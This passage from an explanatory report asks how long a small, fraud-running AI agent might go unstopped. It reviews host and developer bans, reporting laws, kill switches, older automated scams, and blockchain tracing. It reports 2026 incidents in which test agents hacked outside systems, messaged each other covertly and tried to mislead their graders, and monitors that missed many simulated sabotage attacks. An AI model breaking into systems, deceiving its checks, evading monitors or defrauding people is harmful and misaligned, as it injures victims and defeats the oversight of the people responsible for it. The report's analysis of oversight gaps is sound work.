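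These reports can't show the smallest harm that leads to a ban. The companies choose cases that are new or instructive, seldom say how much victims lost, and close many other accounts without describing them. Someone who used a single account to defraud a few people might lose access the same day or go unnoticed, and neither outcome would appear in a report.

### Hosting firms and open-weight models

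A hosting firm usually doesn't look at what its customers run, so it learns of most abuse from outsiders, such as a company whose website is under attack from one of the firm's machines. It also watches for problems that affect its own business, such as unpaid bills or spam that leads other networks to block its addresses. If a slow fraud causes no such problem, the firm may learn of it only if a victim traces the fraud to the firm and complains.

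Investigating a complaint about an account can cost a host more than the account brings in. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and investigating takes an hour of an employee's time, which costs $40. A host that cares only about revenue will either suspend the account without investigating or ignore the complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act makes ignoring it riskier, because a host that knows of illegal activity and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability, even if the harm is small. The Act also requires hosts to report suspected crimes to the authorities, but only those that threaten someone's life or safety, which leaves out most frauds.

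The host matters more when an agent runs an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. The developer then has no account to close and sees none of the agent's text. If the operator pays another company to run the model, that company can still check the traffic and ban the customer. If the operator rents a bare machine, the host can turn it off but normally doesn't know what the agent is writing. A sealed processor would stop the host from reading the agent's memory, but the host could still cut the power.

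When an agent and its model run on a machine at the operator's home, no AI company or hosting firm is involved. An internet provider could disconnect the building, or police could seize the computer, but they would first have to find the machine. A model provider, by contrast, can ban an account without knowing who is behind it.

An agent could also rent from a decentralised network, which pools computers belonging to many owners, so that no single owner could cut it off from the whole network. But Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralised infrastructure, and that its supporters have yet to compare its costs rigorously with those of ordinary hosts. For now, most agents probably depend on at least one company that could close an account they rely on.

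### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. The companies ran the agents themselves, so they had the power to stop them.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, according to the company's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders linked the activity to a test of hacking skills, in which agents were using a shared software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

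The June decision is unusually informative because organizations seldom publish a decision not to act. OpenAI had received an alert, had correctly attributed the activity and had complete control of the machines, but the responders didn't think the activity was serious enough to act on. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant.

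Agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI made the connection after a new alert on 19 July, when it found stolen passwords and keys that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation.

The Medicare breach took much longer to come out because the victim never noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament on 23 November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time, and read some non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September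 it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five more to close the portal. The reporting delay was partly a matter of policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI's voluntary framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for public disclosure. This policy could explain a delay in telling the public, but it is a poor reason for not telling the victim. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

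Services Australia saw no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records and rated the incident "low" in impact, but the prime minister announced an urgent review later that month. The incident became a national matter more because of the intruder's identity than because of the damage. If an unidentified program had made the same intrusion, the response might have been only a repair to the portal.

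Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems in testing. Anthropic's disclosure concerned three organizations and tests going back to April. Meta's model had access to the internet because an outside testing company set up the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

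| Incident | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When it told others | Delay from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 10 days from the first intrusion |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September, the public later that month | 83 days until the email, using Australian dates |
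| Test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |

A breach by an agent with no known operator would probably take longer to discover than those in the table. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own logs. If the agent had run on somebody's private machine, no company would have had those logs, and Services Australia had noticed nothing in 83 days. The table also includes only breaches that somebody eventually found, so its delays understate how long such activity can last.

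However, a company may catch a customer's agent sooner than it caught its own. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for these tests. It reports that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, although it tested this only after it knew what to look for. A victim with good monitoring may also stop an unidentified attacker, as Hugging Face did. This is easier when the attacker performs thousands of actions in a few days than when it takes small sums from people who never tell each other about it.

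### Which incidents the law makes companies report

OpenAI's framework is voluntary, but new laws in California, New York and the EU require AI companies to report some incidents. All three are aimed mainly at the developers of the most capable models.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
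| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things. One is committing, without meaningful human oversight, what would be theft or extortion if a person did it, and theft here includes obtaining money by deception. An agent that defrauds people therefore does one of the listed things, but on far too small a scale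 to qualify. At $300 a victim, it would need more than 3.3 million victims, and their losses would have to count as one incident.

The EU law has no such figure and doesn't say how much property damage is "serious" or whether many small losses count together. One $300 loss almost certainly doesn't qualify, but 1,000 of them might. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. These periods start only when the company learns that its model was involved, and a company that published the model's weights may never find out.

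Most of the 2026 incidents would have fallen outside the California definition. Nobody died or was injured, and no known loss came near $1 billion. The strongest argument for reporting the Hugging Face attack is the deception clause. OpenAI found that agents had tried to mislead the software that graded them, but saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could disagree about whether that meets the clause. The Medicare breach happened outside the EU, but a five-day deadline like the one in the code would have expired around 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

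Under financial reporting rules, a US exchange may have to report suspicious activity worth $2,000, and it has to add related payments together. California's property threshold is 500,000 times higher and applies to each incident separately. Lawmakers wrote the California law for a different purpose, to warn the state of disasters, and a report for every $300 fraud would bury those warnings. But under these incident rules, a company that finds a small fraud by an agent can close the account without reporting it to anyone.

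Australia may set different limits in the AI safety legislation its government plans for 2027. Information Age writes that the Medicare breach strengthened the case for this legislation.

### Emergency shutdowns

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also changed how it responds to alerts. Software now reads models' written reasoning and monitors their actions as they work. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

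Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to pause a test. In June, the responders let the test continue because nothing had convinced them that it needed to stop. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The rule applies to OpenAI's own training and tests, not to agents that customers run. The company reserves its fastest response for serious events, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary. It is also building software to end a test if the people it pages don't answer. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this work to two members of Congress. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".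 The Next Web (2026) notes that people still make the decision for now.

A shutdown procedure that relies on monitoring will fail if the monitoring misses the offence. Axios describes a trial in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI model. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes. If each check had an independent 50% chance of success, an attack would escape all ten checks only about once in 1,000 attempts. Half of the attacks escaped all ten, which suggests that the monitoring consistently missed certain kinds of behaviour. An agent that repeats a small offence 1,000 times may therefore be no more likely to set off an alert than one that commits it once. However, Anthropic designed these attacks to be difficult, and they imitated sabotage rather than petty fraud.

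Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes its target as systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. Neither this bill nor two related ones had become law by early October. Gary Barlet, an executive at the technology company Illumio, told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, work that depended on it could be disrupted overnight. This risk is a strong reason to keep the threshold for shutdown orders high, and it makes them a poor tool against one small agent.

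Narrower switches avoid this problem. Axios reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells one that can stop a single request or a single agent by blocking the credentials it uses. An operator can use it over a trivial loss without disturbing anyone else, but only if the operator has installed it and wants to use it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* adds that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent.

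None of these switches would work on an open-weight model running on a private machine. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic measure that would make advanced AI chips stop working without a valid licence. Axios notes that existing versions of this technology would need stronger protection against tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree on using it. Someone would still have to decide that a particular agent was harmful enough to justify withdrawing the licence.

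## Small automated operations that have lasted for years

AI agents have held money only since 2024, so nobody yet knows whether one that slowly took small amounts would be allowed to run for a decade. Other automated software has taken small amounts from many people for much longer. Researchers have documented how much some of these operations took, how long they ran and what interrupted them.

### Trading bots and the Peraire-Bueno case

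A trade on Ethereum usually waits in public for a few seconds before it enters a block, and whoever assembles the block chooses the order of the trades. Trading bots monitor the waiting trades. If a bot detects a large pending purchase, it can buy the same token first and sell it as soon as the purchase has pushed up the price. The other user still gets the tokens but pays slightly more. Traders call this a sandwich, and they call all profits from the ordering of transactions maximal extractable value, or MEV.

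Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais searched Ethereum's public records from December 2018 to August 2021 for such trades. They counted 750,529 sandwiches, which earned $174 million, an average of about $232 each. Including other kinds of MEV, some of which harm nobody, 11,289 addresses earned a total of $540 million.

The bots were still running in April 2023, when two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from bot operators in 12 seconds. It would take 108,000 average sandwiches to match that sum. Prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud. According to the law firm Steptoe, the indictment alleges that they secretly inserted and reordered transactions within a block. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* calls the case the first criminal prosecution to centre on MEV, which means that none of the hundreds of thousands of earlier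 sandwiches had led to one.

Size probably explains part of the difference. The operators lost millions at once, noticed immediately and had good reason to complain, while someone who overpays by a few dollars may never find out. The law also treats the two acts differently. A stockbroker who trades ahead of a client breaks a duty to that client, but a bot's operator owes the other user no such duty, and that user had accepted a range of prices in advance. Sandwich bots may therefore have survived because nobody has shown that they break the law. If so, their long run isn't evidence of an enforcement threshold.

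The $25 million was enough to bring charges, but not to make up for a doubtful legal theory in an area where the law was unclear. Unchained reports that prosecutors described a "bait and switch", while the defence compared the brothers' actions to stealing a base in baseball. The two sides also disagreed over whether the brothers had to know they were breaking the law. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury deliberated for three days after a three-week trial and could not agree. The judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025), but in November 2026 the judge ruled for the brothers, as Villani reported.

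### Address poisoning

Address poisoning is much easier to call a crime. An Ethereum address has 40 characters, and many wallets show only the first and last few. A scammer creates an address that looks like one the victim has paid and makes it appear in the victim's payment history. If the victim later copies the wrong address from that history, the money goes to the scammer, and no bank can reverse the payment.

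Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, scanned Ethereum and BNB Chain from July 2022 to June 2024 for lookalike addresses that appeared soon after someone sent a stablecoin. They found 270 million poisoning attempts aimed at 17 million addresses. Only 6,633 payments, worth $83.8 million, went to lookalike addresses.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
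| Successes | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total loss | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median loss | $2,160 | $85 |
| Average loss | $45,653 | $1,164 |
| Average takings per attempt | $4.57 | 1.8 cents |
| Approximate cost of an attempt | $1 | 1 cent |

About one attempt in 10,000 succeeded on Ethereum and one in 52,000 on BNB Chain, but attempts cost so little that the scam was still profitable. The 30 biggest losses made up 67% of the Ethereum total, and the largest was $20 million.

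Most victims lost modest sums, but the operations were large. Tsuchiya and colleagues linked attempts that shared a transaction or an address, and sorted nearly all of them into 49 groups. The seven biggest took $70.6 million in total. After transaction fees, each made a profit of between $683,000 and $26.3 million, with a median of $4.6 million. For each of the seven, the victims' combined losses were therefore far above any minimum that a prosecutor is likely to set. None of the attacks came from anyone on the US sanctions list.

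Guan and Li (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, found even more concentration: four entities controlled 98% of the lookalike addresses and collected nearly 92% of the profits. Tsuchiya and colleagues think this method mistakenly merged separate groups, because some bots copy other people's attacks and so appear to connect them. By either count, a handful of operators caused most of the harm.

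Several of the biggest groups stopped around May 2024, and nobody has established why. That month, one victim sent about $70 million in tokens to a lookalike address. The thief returned most of it within weeks, after the victim asked for it back in messages sent through the blockchain. Publicity about that theft could have frightened other groups, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The scam continued, and on 5 June 2024 attackers made more than three million attempts on BNB Chain. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers more tokens and a longer period, from November 2022 to May 2025. It reports 4,209 mistaken payments on Ethereum worth $166 million, including the $70 million that the thief mostly gave back. It traces about $38 million of the proceeds into Tornado Cash, which was under US sanctions for most of that time.

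Blockaid, a company that sells security tools for crypto wallets, reports a far higher success rate since January 2025, with 316,000 successes from 65.4 million poisoning transactions, or about one in 200. Part of the gap arises because the earlier study counted attempts, and one transaction can contain many. Measured per transaction, the earlier study's rate was about one in 2,700, still only about a thirteenth of Blockaid's. Blockaid gains customers if the danger looks greater, so its figure needs independent confirmation. The company also notes that an Ethereum upgrade in December 2025 cut transaction fees to about a sixth of their previous level, which makes each attempt cheaper.

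Criminals also steal from individual wallets more directly, for example by obtaining the private key. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted 158,000 such thefts in 2025, up from 54,000 in 2022. The 2025 thefts affected at least 80,000 people and totaled $713 million, or about $4,500 per theft. That was less than half the $1.5 billion Chainalysis estimated for 2024. The theft from Bybit in February 2025 was worth twice as much as all 158,000 combined.

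### Mining malware

Some cryptocurrencies pay people for mining, the computing work that keeps the blockchain running. Mining malware makes other people's computers do this work and sends the reward to the criminal. Each victim's computer slows down and uses somewhat more electricity, but the victim may never suspect a crime. Most of these criminals mine Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom.

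For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019, of which about a million were miners. They extracted wallet addresses from the code and grouped samples that shared a wallet or other infrastructure into campaigns. Miners usually work through pools, which combine the work of many computers and divide the reward. Several pools publish what they pay to each wallet, so the researchers could see earnings even in Monero, a cryptocurrency whose own records are private.

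The pools had paid 2,235 campaigns a total of 741,000 Monero, worth about $58 million. Ten campaigns earned more than all the others combined. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil don't give a median, but in their breakdown 90% of campaigns earned less than 100 Monero, or about $5,400 at the average price they used, though they write 99% in the text. They appear to have rounded each campaign's length to whole years, so a length of zero would mean less than about six months.

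| Monero earned | Campaigns | Lasted 0 years | Lasted 1 year | Lasted 2 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 41.5% | 56.5% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

The smallest campaigns were the first to disappear, though they should have lasted longest if staying small protected them. This doesn't prove that being small is dangerous, because a campaign that runs for longer has more time to earn, and half of the smallest ones started only in 2018, a year or so before the data ended. A few campaigns did last for years on modest earnings. One ran from August 2014 to February 2019 and received about $95,000 at the prices of the time, or roughly $21,000 a year. Its operator would have made far more by keeping the coins until Monero's price rose.

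Mining pools can interrupt a campaign by refusing to pay its wallet. In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets of the most profitable campaign, which had earned about $20 million. One pool banned two of the wallets the following month, after more than 13,000 IP addresses had connected to it to mine for them. The operator moved to another pool, and payments then fell considerably. Monero also changed its mining algorithm that month, so the ban may not have been the main reason for the fall. A smaller campaign, which had earned about $651,000, also switched pools after a ban and continued.

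Other pools refused to ban wallets even when they received evidence of malware. The most cooperative pool blocked only wallets with many connections. Its threshold for intervening was therefore a number of machines rather than an amount of money, and a proven link to malware was not enough on its own.

The algorithm changes were much more disruptive. Monero's developers made them to keep out specialised mining hardware, but everyone mining Monero then had to update their software, including criminals using infected computers. About 72% of campaigns were no longer being paid after the change in April 2018, 89% after the one in October and 96% after the one in March 2019. Those shares include campaigns that had ended earlier for other reasons, and some operators may have updated their software after the study ended. Still, a routine change not aimed at criminals seems to have stopped more campaigns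 than the bans did, without anyone having to identify an operator. Some victims saw no benefit because their computers kept mining with the outdated software, which used their electricity but earned nothing.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker, a worm that spread by itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses each day for instructions. Within months, a group of companies and researchers had taken over or blocked most of those addresses, which cut the worm's creators off from the infected machines but did not remove the worm.

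Conficker's authors had made some use of the worm by then. In April 2009 they got an update through to some of the infected machines, and it installed a program selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. The losses, which all came through one network, led law enforcement agencies to put more effort into the case. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people connected with the $72 million fraud, but they may not have caught the people who wrote the worm. Cluley, in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, writes that as far as he knows, the authors remain free and Microsoft never paid its $250,000 reward for information about them.

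*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) estimates how the number of infected machines changed in 62 countries. It uses logs from the servers that had taken over the worm's web addresses, which recorded every machine that tried to make contact from February 2009 to September 2014. After six years nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to 1,000. Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed* quotes Asghari as saying that the remaining users "might remain infected forever".

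Some countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn their customers about infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in those countries. People involved in the German and Dutch centres said they had passed the Conficker data to providers, so the providers there probably knew which customers to contact. The providers may have decided that a worm nobody controlled was not worth the cost of the calls.

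That decision would have been reasonable only if the infection were harmless, but a machine with Conficker was usually open to other malware too. Asghari and colleagues compared their logs with those for GameoverZeus, a newer, more dangerous network of infected computers. About 15% of the internet addresses in the GameoverZeus logs also appeared in the Conficker logs, or 6% when they compared the logs day by day. By ignoring Conficker, providers may have missed an easy way to find customers with more serious infections.

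### Agents that have held money

The best-known AI agent with money is Terminal of Truths (or Truth Terminal), a chatbot whose GOAT tokens came to be worth more than $1 million. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built it and let it post on social media. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Ayrey ran the software and managed the wallet, so he could have stopped it at any time, and nobody else is known to have tried to stop it.

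People have put more effort into taking agents' money than into switching agents off. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to give away its funds, and invited the public to pay to try to persuade it otherwise. The 482nd message succeeded, and its author received about $47,000. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets, and made it send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. Its operators moved it to new servers and changed its keys, which they could do only because they still controlled it. Thieves don't need a court order or proof of wrongdoing, so an agent too small to interest the police could still lose all its money.

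More recent projects aim to build agents that earn enough to cover their own costs. In February 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, software for agents that buy their computing with stablecoins and stop running when they run out of money. These agents are designed to rent their servers and models through Conway, which could presumably close their accounts. There are no reliable public figures on how much they have earned or how long they have lasted. Most of the x402 sellers that Ling and colleagues studied had earned very little, which suggests that covering costs this way is hard.

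Marino and Juels cite an estimate that as many as a million AI agents use blockchains, but most of these could be ordinary trading tools whose owners supply the money and keep the profits. No public record describes an agent that paid for itself through petty fraud over a long period. An agent that did so might look like any other small account.

### How far the comparison holds

People maintained the older operations. When a pool banned a wallet, somebody chose another pool, and when Monero changed its algorithm, some operators updated their malware. An AI agent that can write code might do this work itself, so a routine software change could be less of an obstacle to it than it was to most mining campaigns. Human operators also get arrested, lose interest or decide they have made enough. An agent whose deployer has left can't be arrested and may have no reason to stop. Most criminals also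 eventually want ordinary money, and they often get it through an exchange that checks identities. An agent that spends its income on computing can avoid that step, although it still has to find a host that accepts its tokens.

Costs also differ. Conficker and the mining malware ran on their victims' computers, so they could survive without income, and Conficker lasted for years after it had stopped earning anything. An agent on a rented server stops when it can't pay its bills, even if no one has noticed it. Address poisoning is a closer parallel because the scammers had to pay a fee for every attempt, and smaller groups sometimes lost money.

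In these cases, "small" can describe either each victim's loss or the operation's total takings. The typical victim of address poisoning on BNB Chain lost $85, but the groups that ran most of the Ethereum attacks made millions. These attacks are examples of what Wall called the de minimis trap, in which many minor losses hide a major crime. They don't show what would happen to an operation that took only a few thousand dollars in total. The small mining campaigns are closer to that case, and most ended within a year or so, though seldom because anyone had decided to stop them.

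All of these studies also miss operations that nobody detected. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil generally counted a program as malware only if at least ten antivirus companies had flagged it, and Tsuchiya and colleagues looked only for thefts that began with a stablecoin payment. An operation they missed could have run longer than any in their data. The choice of cases creates the opposite bias, because Conficker became famous partly for lasting so long. For every operation that lasted six years, there may be hundreds that failed in their first few months, and few researchers study those.

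## How tracing links small payments and reopens old cases

A public blockchain keeps every payment permanently, so investigators can still discover an operation that escaped notice at the time. Ten years after a $3 loss that the victim may have forgotten, the ledger will still show it, along with every other payment to the same address. Investigators who connect those payments can treat many small offences as one large one. This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent could take small sums indefinitely.

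### How clustering works

Clustering means inferring from transaction patterns that one party controls several addresses. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues used two clustering rules for Bitcoin, where one transaction can draw on several addresses.

The co-spending rule treats all the addresses that pay into a transaction as controlled by one party, because spending from each requires its private key and people rarely share keys. Bitcoin users must spend the whole of any sum an address has received, so any excess goes back to the payer as change, often at a new address. If exactly one of the receiving addresses has never appeared before, the change rule treats it as the payer's.

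Suppose a fraudster takes $300 from each of three victims, at addresses A, B and C. Ignoring fees, he then makes two payments:

1. He buys goods for $500, paying from A and B. The seller's address, which has appeared before, receives $500. A new address, D, receives the remaining $100.
2. A month later he sends $400 to his account at an exchange, paying from C and D.

Co-spending links A to B, and C to D. The change rule links D to A and B, so all four addresses form one cluster. Investigators can treat the three complaints as a single $900 fraud, and the exchange can tell them who owns the account.

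Meiklejohn and colleagues identified their clusters by making 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other services, and noting the addresses those services used. This gave them names for 1,070 addresses, and clustering extended those names to more than 1.8 million.

Meiklejohn and colleagues' first version of the change rule had an estimated error rate of 13%. They reduced this to 1% by allowing for a betting site that paid winnings back to the address that placed the bet, and to 0.17% by waiting a week to see whether a supposed change address received another payment. The results still included a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that combined the exchange Mt. Gox with Silk Road, an online drug market. A single false link merges the two clusters it connects, so even a low error rate can produce a large false cluster. They then excluded two ambiguous payment patterns and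 removed some false links by hand.

Neither rule works on Ethereum or Base, where an ordinary payment comes from one account and leaves no change. Analysts use other clues, such as deposit addresses. Exchanges often give each customer a personal one, so two accounts that pay into the same address probably belong to the same customer. In 2020 Friedhelm Victor used this and similar clues to group 17.9% of active Ethereum accounts by likely owner.

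### Accuracy and the courts

Tests on real data suggest that clustering misses many addresses but rarely adds wrong ones. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) describes a test on 37,585 Bitcoin wallets whose contents a software flaw exposed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that co-spending alone can identify more than 69% of the addresses in wallets of this kind.

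Change is harder to recognise. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many clues separately. One was that people tend to pay round amounts, which suggests that the uneven sum is the change. The loosest version of this clue found 46.7% of change addresses, more than any other clue, with a false positive rate of 1.2%.

In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) tested Chainalysis, the commercial product that police use most. They compared its attributions with data from three illicit services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, with false positives below 0.5%. They regard the attributions as a reliable lower bound, but found it hard to generalise when they added a second company's data. All three services were large, so the test doesn't show how well the software would link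 a few dozen addresses belonging to one agent.

A US court had accepted such evidence before that study appeared. In March 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering and other offences for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. Chainalysis's software, Reactor, had attributed more than 900,000 addresses to the service. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports the defence's objection that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor and that its error rate was unknown.

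The judge admitted the evidence anyway. An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' records regularly confirmed Reactor's results, and Reactor had correctly attributed undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog. A cooperating defendant in another matter had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. At that rate, about 770 of the 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses would be wrong, but a single review can't establish how accurate other clusters are. The court noted that prosecutors also had forum posts, internet records and material found in Sterlingov's possession.

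Sterlingov received a 150-month prison sentence, according to *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough.

Later defendants may challenge the software's error rate more forcefully. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* says that the official notes to the federal rule on expert evidence, amended in 2023, tell judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the government argued in the Sterlingov case that if Reactor's detailed rules became public, criminals could change their behaviour to avoid them. That concern is reasonable,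 but keeping the rules secret makes the error rate harder to estimate and limits how thoroughly outsiders can check the software.

### Thefts that investigators solved years later

On 2 August 2016 a hacker took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex in more than 2,000 transactions. Over the next five years about a fifth of the money moved through a long series of accounts, including some at a dark-web market and exchanges. Investigators followed it to Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a married couple in New York. One clue was a $500 Walmart gift card, bought with bitcoin and partly spent through an account in Morgan's name.

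On 31 January 2022 investigators decrypted a file in Lichtenstein's online storage that held the private keys. They seized about 94,000 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion by then, and arrested the couple on 8 February. Lichtenstein later admitted the hack and received five years in prison, and Morgan received 18 months. The usual five-year limit for bringing federal charges over the hack had passed, but the couple had continued to launder the money, so prosecutors charged them with conspiring to launder it. An AI agent that kept taking money would likewise keep committing new offences.

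James Zhong took about 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road in September 2012. He opened about nine accounts, deposited bitcoin and triggered more than 140 withdrawals so quickly that the site paid out far more than he had put in. Silk Road was a criminal enterprise, so its operators were unlikely to report the theft to the police, and the site closed the following year. On 9 November 2021 agents searched Zhong's house in Georgia and seized 50,676 bitcoin, worth about $3.4 billion. CNBC later reported that investigators had identified him through a payment of about $800 to an exchange that checked its customers' identities. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

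Both cases show that a small payment can expose a large theft years later, and that passing money through many addresses may only delay the discovery. They don't show that investigators would reopen a small case, because a trail that leads to more than $3 billion is clearly worth months of work.

But Zhong's theft was much smaller when he committed it. Bitcoin cost about $12 in September 2012, so he took roughly $600,000, or around $4,000 per withdrawal. The price then rose more than 5,000-fold while he kept most of the stolen bitcoin. An unsolved theft can therefore cross an enforcement threshold just because the stolen asset gains value. This is unlikely to happen with an agent that holds stablecoins or spends its income on computing.

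A more recent case involved a smaller sum, though still more than 180,000 times the size of a $300 fraud. In April 2021 someone robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Uranium Finance twice, taking about $1.4 million and then $53.3 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maryland Man Charged Over $53m Uranium Finance Crypto Hack* reports that investigators recovered about $31 million in crypto in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Pokemon collector found guilty in US$55 million crypto hack case*, a jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta on 7 October 2026, although he had used Tornado Cash and spent some of the money on rare trading cards.

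### Small payments that investigators joined

A few investigations did connect much smaller payments. On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous people, and promised to double any bitcoin that followers sent them. They received more than 400 payments totalling about $118,000, an average of just under $300. Investigators connected the hackers' bitcoin payments and forum accounts to exchange accounts opened with driving licences, and authorities announced charges against three people on 31 July.

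Welcome to Video, a website that sold recordings of child sexual abuse, received even smaller payments. It took in at least 7,300 bitcoin payments worth more than $370,000 in total, or about $50 each. Investigators traced the payments to customers' accounts at exchanges, and by October 2019 police had arrested 337 users in 38 countries.

Neither sum was large by the standards of federal fraud cases, so being small doesn't by itself protect a $300 payment from investigation. But the Twitter hack was international news within hours, and police give child abuse a higher priority than petty fraud. An agent that quietly overcharged 400 strangers would attract neither that publicity nor that priority.

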